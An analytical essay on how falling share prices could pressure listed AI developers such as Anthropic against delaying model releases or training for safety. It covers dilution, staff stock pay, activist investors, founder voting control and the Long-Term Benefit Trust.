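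IBM had the most exposed workforce of the largest US companies in Eisfeldt and colleagues' ranking, because so many of its employees do work that a language model can speed up. It also develops its own models, called Granite, but Borri and colleagues count those among the 36 releases from outside the frontier group. A fall in IBM's shares after a rival's launch could reflect its staff, its customers or its models, and knowing its workforce exposure would not help identify which.

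Most of the evidence concerns exposure, and researchers don't agree on how to measure it. Borri and colleagues converted their measure into scores for occupations, which were almost unrelated to the task scores from Eisfeldt and colleagues. The company rankings from Borri and colleagues are also surprising. Among S&P 500 companies, the advertising software company AppLovin had the highest average exposure, while the chip designer AMD was near the bottom. A beta estimated from 13 weekly returns is very noisy, so the results for large groups are more reliable than those for single companies.

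Companies exposed to AI have often done well over longer periods. European companies with AI exposure earned about 1.3 percentage points more per quarter than comparable ones, according to EconoTimes' *European firms with AI exposure earn higher stock returns, ECB finds*. Chou, Chen and He found in *OpenAI's technological announcements* that AI-related shares in Taiwan outperformed those of similar companies around OpenAI's news, and by more in longer windows. The widening gap could mean that investors needed time to digest the news, or that AI shares were rising every week regardless of announcements.

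Adoption is harder to observe because companies often talk about AI before they use it. Researchers at the European Central Bank used language models to classify what S&P 500 companies said about AI on earnings calls as opportunity, adoption or risk. Companies with early and high exposure had stronger share returns, but their profit expectations improved only modestly. Investors may therefore have been paying for hopes about AI more than for benefits that analysts could already see.

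Very little of this research addresses how a firm's rank in AI affects its shares. Borri and colleagues chose their frontier group by company, using a list of five, rather than by model quality. The group therefore includes Llama 4, which disappointed developers, while xAI's Grok 4, one of the strongest models available when it came out, is in the other group. They also measure the reaction of the whole market, not whether, for example, Google's shares fall when Anthropic releases a better model. The DeepSeek and Kimi studies come closer because they follow rival developers' shares, but each covers only a couple of releases.

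In OpenRouter's data for the 90 days ending in April 2026, only 35% of the ten highest-earning models were still in the top ten after 12 weeks, compared with 80% of developers. After four weeks, the figures were 70% and 92%. Models therefore often lose their place within months, but their developers usually stay near the top. That is mildly reassuring for a developer considering a six-week delay. But the developers that stayed near the top presumably did so by releasing new models, so the figures can't show what would have happened to one that stopped.

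### No sample of voluntary delays

None of these studies includes a sample of developers that chose to wait. A calendar of model releases omits any model that a developer withheld, and it lists a late model by its release date, without showing when the model could have been ready.

The nearest substitute is Italy's temporary restriction of ChatGPT, which the country's data protection authority imposed on March 31, 2023. The service returned about four weeks later. Jeremy Bertomeu, Yupeng Lin, Yibin Liu and Zhenghui Ni compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%, according to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*.

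The 8.7% loss is far too large to be explained by four weeks without a chatbot. A month's profit is usually worth less than 1% of a company's market value, and few businesses depended on ChatGPT in early 2023. Investors may have taken the ban as a sign that Italy would regulate AI strictly for years, or the exposed companies' shares may have fallen partly for other reasons. The study measures losses at companies that might have used ChatGPT. OpenAI was unlisted, so nobody could observe how the ban affected its value. The study also doesn't show how investors react when a developer chooses to hold back, because Italy imposed the ban.

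A proper study of how investors react to restraint would include every time a listed developer publicly delayed, limited or withheld a model it could have released, including the many cases that no newspaper connected to a share price. There have been too few cases so far for such a study. If share prices typically move 3% a day for other reasons, researchers would need about 18 unrelated delays to have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 2%, and about 71 to detect a loss of 1%. Google's pause of Gemini's images of people and Anthropic's training delay are two of the few clear examples.

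More cases would not solve a second selection problem: companies choose when to hold back. A developer with plenty of cash and a strong model is secure enough to announce a delay, as Anthropic did. One that expects its shares to collapse will probably release the model anyway, or delay it quietly and cite engineering problems. The delays that researchers can observe will therefore come mostly from companies that expected little harm to their share price, and the average reaction will understate what a weaker developer would lose.

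## How a share price can influence a decision to hold back

A fall in market value doesn't reduce a company's cash, so a company that had planned to delay a model can still afford the delay. The fall matters only if it changes somebody's decision, which can happen when the company needs to sell new shares, pays its staff in shares, or has shareholders who could replace the board.

### Raising money with cheaper shares

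Suppose a developer has 5 billion shares priced at $100 each and needs to raise $50 billion by selling new ones. It announces a delay, and the price falls 10% before the sale.

| | Before the fall | After a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | $100 | $90 |
| Market value | $500 billion | $450 billion |
| New shares needed | 500 million | 556 million |
| Existing owners' stake after the sale | 90.9% | 90.0% |

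Because of the fall, existing owners give up an extra 0.9 percentage points of the company. This extra dilution makes them poorer only if the fall was a mistake. If the delay did reduce the company's value to $450 billion, the new shareholders pay a fair price, and the existing owners lose nothing beyond the original $50 billion. If the fall was a mistake, the company will be worth $550 billion once it has the new cash. The existing owners' 90% will be worth $495 billion, so they will have given $5 billion to the new shareholders, who paid too little.

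That is a tenth of the loss a newspaper would report, and a company that can borrow or wait for its shares to recover may avoid even that. A bigger fall is more serious for a company that can't wait. Zhipu sold new shares days before Moonshot released Kimi K3. At the price two trading days after the release, it would have had to sell almost 80% more shares to raise the same amount.

Even very profitable companies sometimes need outside money. In 2026, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI construction, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. Anthropic raised its money shortly before announcing its training delay. It already had $131 billion and expected to keep about $117 billion more from its listing and an accompanying private share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Contracts required it to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months from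 September 30. At that rate its cash would last more than three years, so a fall in its share price in the winter of 2026 would not have left it short of money.

The contracts are a bigger constraint over a longer period. Zinner puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Most of those payments continue when training stops. At the current rate, six weeks of payments come to about $8 billion, although Anthropic can still use the computers to serve customers. If a long pause slowed its revenue, Anthropic might have to sell shares when investors were least willing to buy them.

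### Staff pay and acquisitions

AI companies pay their engineers partly in shares, usually delivered in installments over several years. If the share price falls from $100 to $90, an engineer who is due 10,000 shares stands to receive $900,000 instead of $1 million. If a rival's shares have held steady, its job offers now look better. The company can make up the difference by giving the engineer another 1,111 shares, but doing that for thousands of employees dilutes other shareholders' stakes.

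Recruiting can get easier after a company's share price falls. Companies usually set new stock grants in dollars, so someone who joins at the lower price gets more shares and gains more if the price recovers. Some researchers also want to work for a cautious company. Employees who already hold a lot of shares are the most likely to object to a delay. Anthropic's listing gave some employees a chance to sell, as Tom's Hardware expected in *Anthropic files for IPO*, but it also let them check the share price every day.

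Companies can buy other companies with shares too. A $10 billion acquisition takes 100 million shares at $100 and about 111 million at $90, so the buyer gives up a larger stake in itself when its share price is lower, as it would in a share sale. The seller may also demand cash if it expects the shares to keep falling.

A low share price can also make a company a takeover target. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2012) found that a drop in valuation from the 75th to the 25th percentile raised the chance of a takeover by seven percentage points, compared with an average chance of 6%. The study used price falls that occurred because mutual funds had to sell shares when their investors withdrew money, which makes it more likely that the low prices caused the bids. Managers who fear losing their jobs in a takeover therefore have a reason to keep the price up.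 But this threat is remote for a company worth more than $1 trillion, since hardly anyone could afford to buy it.

### Executives' wealth and activist investors

Executives often own a lot of their company's shares. Each of Anthropic's co-founders has about 240 million, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the closing price on November 30, 2026, that stake was worth about $25.5 billion, so a 10% fall would reduce its value by about $2.6 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so the loss on the shares they plan to keep would be about $0.5 billion. They are probably rich enough to accept that loss, though they may care about what the donated money could have done. A hired chief executive with a smaller fortune and a less secure job might find the same percentage loss much harder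 to accept.

Activist investors buy a stake in a company and push it to change course by criticizing its managers in public or proposing new directors. A low share price makes the stake cheaper and helps them persuade other shareholders that the managers have failed. Shareholders can also sue, as they did over Apple's delayed Siri upgrade.

Criticism may have some effect even when the critics can't win a vote. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe, and Anthropic's quarterly investor calls could become brutal.

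### Evidence that prices change decisions

*The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012), a review with the same main title as the takeover study, gives three reasons why a share price might affect what managers do. They may learn something from it, their pay may depend on it, or they may irrationally treat it as an anchor. Managers may learn from the price because investors as a group may know more than they do about the company's customers, its competitors and the state of the economy, even though managers know the company better than any single investor does.

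Some evidence that managers learn from share prices comes from mergers. A 2005 study by Yuanzhi Luo found that companies were much more likely to cancel an acquisition if their shares did badly when they announced it. This held where learning was most plausible, when the company could still back out and investors probably knew something its managers did not. An earlier study had found no such effect. Other researchers found that investment follows share prices more closely at companies whose prices reflect more of investors' private information.

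Economists disagree about how much share prices affect investment. In 1990 Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found that share returns add little to a prediction of a company's investment once its sales and cash flow are known, and concluded that the stock market was something of a sideshow. Bond and colleagues reply that an average can hide rare but important cases. On most flights, a pilot may learn little from the instruments beyond what is visible through the window, but they are very valuable if they occasionally prevent a crash.

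None of this research is about AI developers that delay a model for safety, and a share price would be a poor guide to that decision. Investors may well know better than Anthropic how quickly its customers would leave for Google. They know much less about whether its next model is dangerous, because that evidence comes from tests inside the company. Much of the harm from a serious accident would also fall on people who own no shares, so the price would not reflect it.

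Share prices are even harder to interpret because investors also guess how managers will respond to them. Suppose a six-month delay would cut a company's value by 10%, but investors think there is a 50% chance that the managers will cancel the delay immediately if the shares fall. The shares will then drop by only about 5%. Managers who take that drop as the full cost of the delay will underestimate the cost by half.

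Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), and 78% said they would give up some of the company's value for smoother profits. If a quarter's profit looked likely to miss its target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% said they would postpone a new project even at a small loss of value.

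The executives' main reasons for wanting to hit targets concerned investors and their own careers. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one said. Some 82% agreed that hitting targets helps maintain or raise the share price, and 77% agreed that it helps the management team's reputation, but only 40% mentioned employee bonuses.

Only about a tenth of the people contacted for the survey responded, and they were describing what they would do in a hypothetical quarter. But executives have little reason to exaggerate how much value they would sacrifice, so the true figures may be higher.

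Pressure for quarterly profits could either help or hurt restraint, and it threatens a delayed release more than a delayed training run. Training a new model costs money now and brings in revenue later, so a manager trying to hit this quarter's target might be happy to postpone it. The same manager would want to release a finished model immediately so it can start earning money, and might cut safety research along with other spending.

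Managers can also react to the prospect of a fall in the share price. Google gave up much of its caution over chatbots before its share price had clearly suffered, so a company with a steady share price may still be under this pressure.

### Who can afford to ignore a fall

Shareholders can force a change only if they have enough votes. The figures for Alphabet and Meta are from 2025, and those for Anthropic are from its November 2026 prospectus.

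| Company | Votes on general matters | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half | All voting shareholders, so in practice the two founders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% | All voting shareholders, so in practice Zuckerberg |
| Apple | No shareholder is close to a majority | All shareholders |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders jointly have 50.1% | A trust chooses four of seven, and the co-founders' votes decide the other three |

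Page, Brin and Zuckerberg hold shares that carry ten votes each. No activist investor can outvote them, but they may still pay attention to their share price. Shortly before Meta's shares fell in October 2022, the investment firm Altimeter Capital published an open letter asking the company to cut staff and spending. Zuckerberg announced 11,000 job cuts two weeks after the fall. Falling revenue was a good reason for cuts anyway, but he was evidently willing to give shareholders some of what they wanted.

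Apple's shareholders could replace its board if enough of them agreed. Apple's size is some protection against this, because even 1% of the company cost about $45 billion in June 2026. Apple spends tens of billions of dollars a year buying back its shares, so a temporary fall in the price can benefit long-term shareholders by letting the company buy more shares for the same money. A fall can hurt the shareholders of a company that needs to sell shares, because it has to sell more of them to raise the same amount.

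Investors don't seem to mind founder control much. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have listed in the US since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause of the better returns, since founders of the most promising companies may be in the best position to demand it.

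### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic has more elaborate protections than the other three. Its status as a public benefit corporation gives directors legal grounds to accept a lower share price, but does not require them to delay anything. Axios suggested that this status could lead some investors to pay less for its shares. If so, the price would already reflect some of the cost of restraint, and a later delay should lower it less.

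Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds a single class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Any four of them can decide how to use that vote, as Wise (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Selling more shares to the public does not dilute it. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, have no vote on general matters. Anthropic warned public shareholders in its prospectus that they generally could not change the result of any vote.

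This control has two weak points. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the class A shares, most of which belong to people with a financial interest in the share price. The control also expires if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four directors and can remove them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust's five members as financially disinterested. Unlike most trusts, it exists to serve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees choose their successors. In October 2026 one seat was empty, and the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national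 security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

The trustees lose nothing when the share price falls, so they are well placed to support directors who approve an unpopular delay. But they cannot order a delay, because the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the chief executive refused to slow down, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would then have to overrule or fire the chief executive. That could take longer than training the model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

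### The case that money still decides

Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees have class E shares, which let them vote on a few matters. The trustees' independence therefore depends partly on people who own a lot of Anthropic stock, although many of them joined because of the company's mission and might vote to keep the trust strong.

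*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, argues that the need for capital had weakened Anthropic's commitments well before the company went public. Its original 2023 safety policy implied that it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. According to the essay, investors were paying for rapid growth, which a pause would interrupt, and contracts for computing power made stopping even more expensive.

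The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that investors caused the change. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, gave a different reason. He said it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Both explanations can be true, since investors would care less about a pause if no rival could exploit it.

Anthropic was also willing to lose money over safety that same month. It refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions, lost a $200 million contract, and told a court that billions of dollars of revenue were at risk. In May, investors still provided another $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion, probably because of its extraordinary growth.

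The essay named three findings that would prove its argument wrong. One was that Anthropic, once it had listed shares, would delay something important and tell shareholders why. Anthropic did this in November 2026, and its shares rose. A critic could reasonably answer that a six-week delay is too short to count, especially for a company that had just raised more than $100 billion. A pause long enough to use up that cash would be a much harder test, because Anthropic would then need investors to buy new shares, and neither the founders' votes nor the trust can make them buy.
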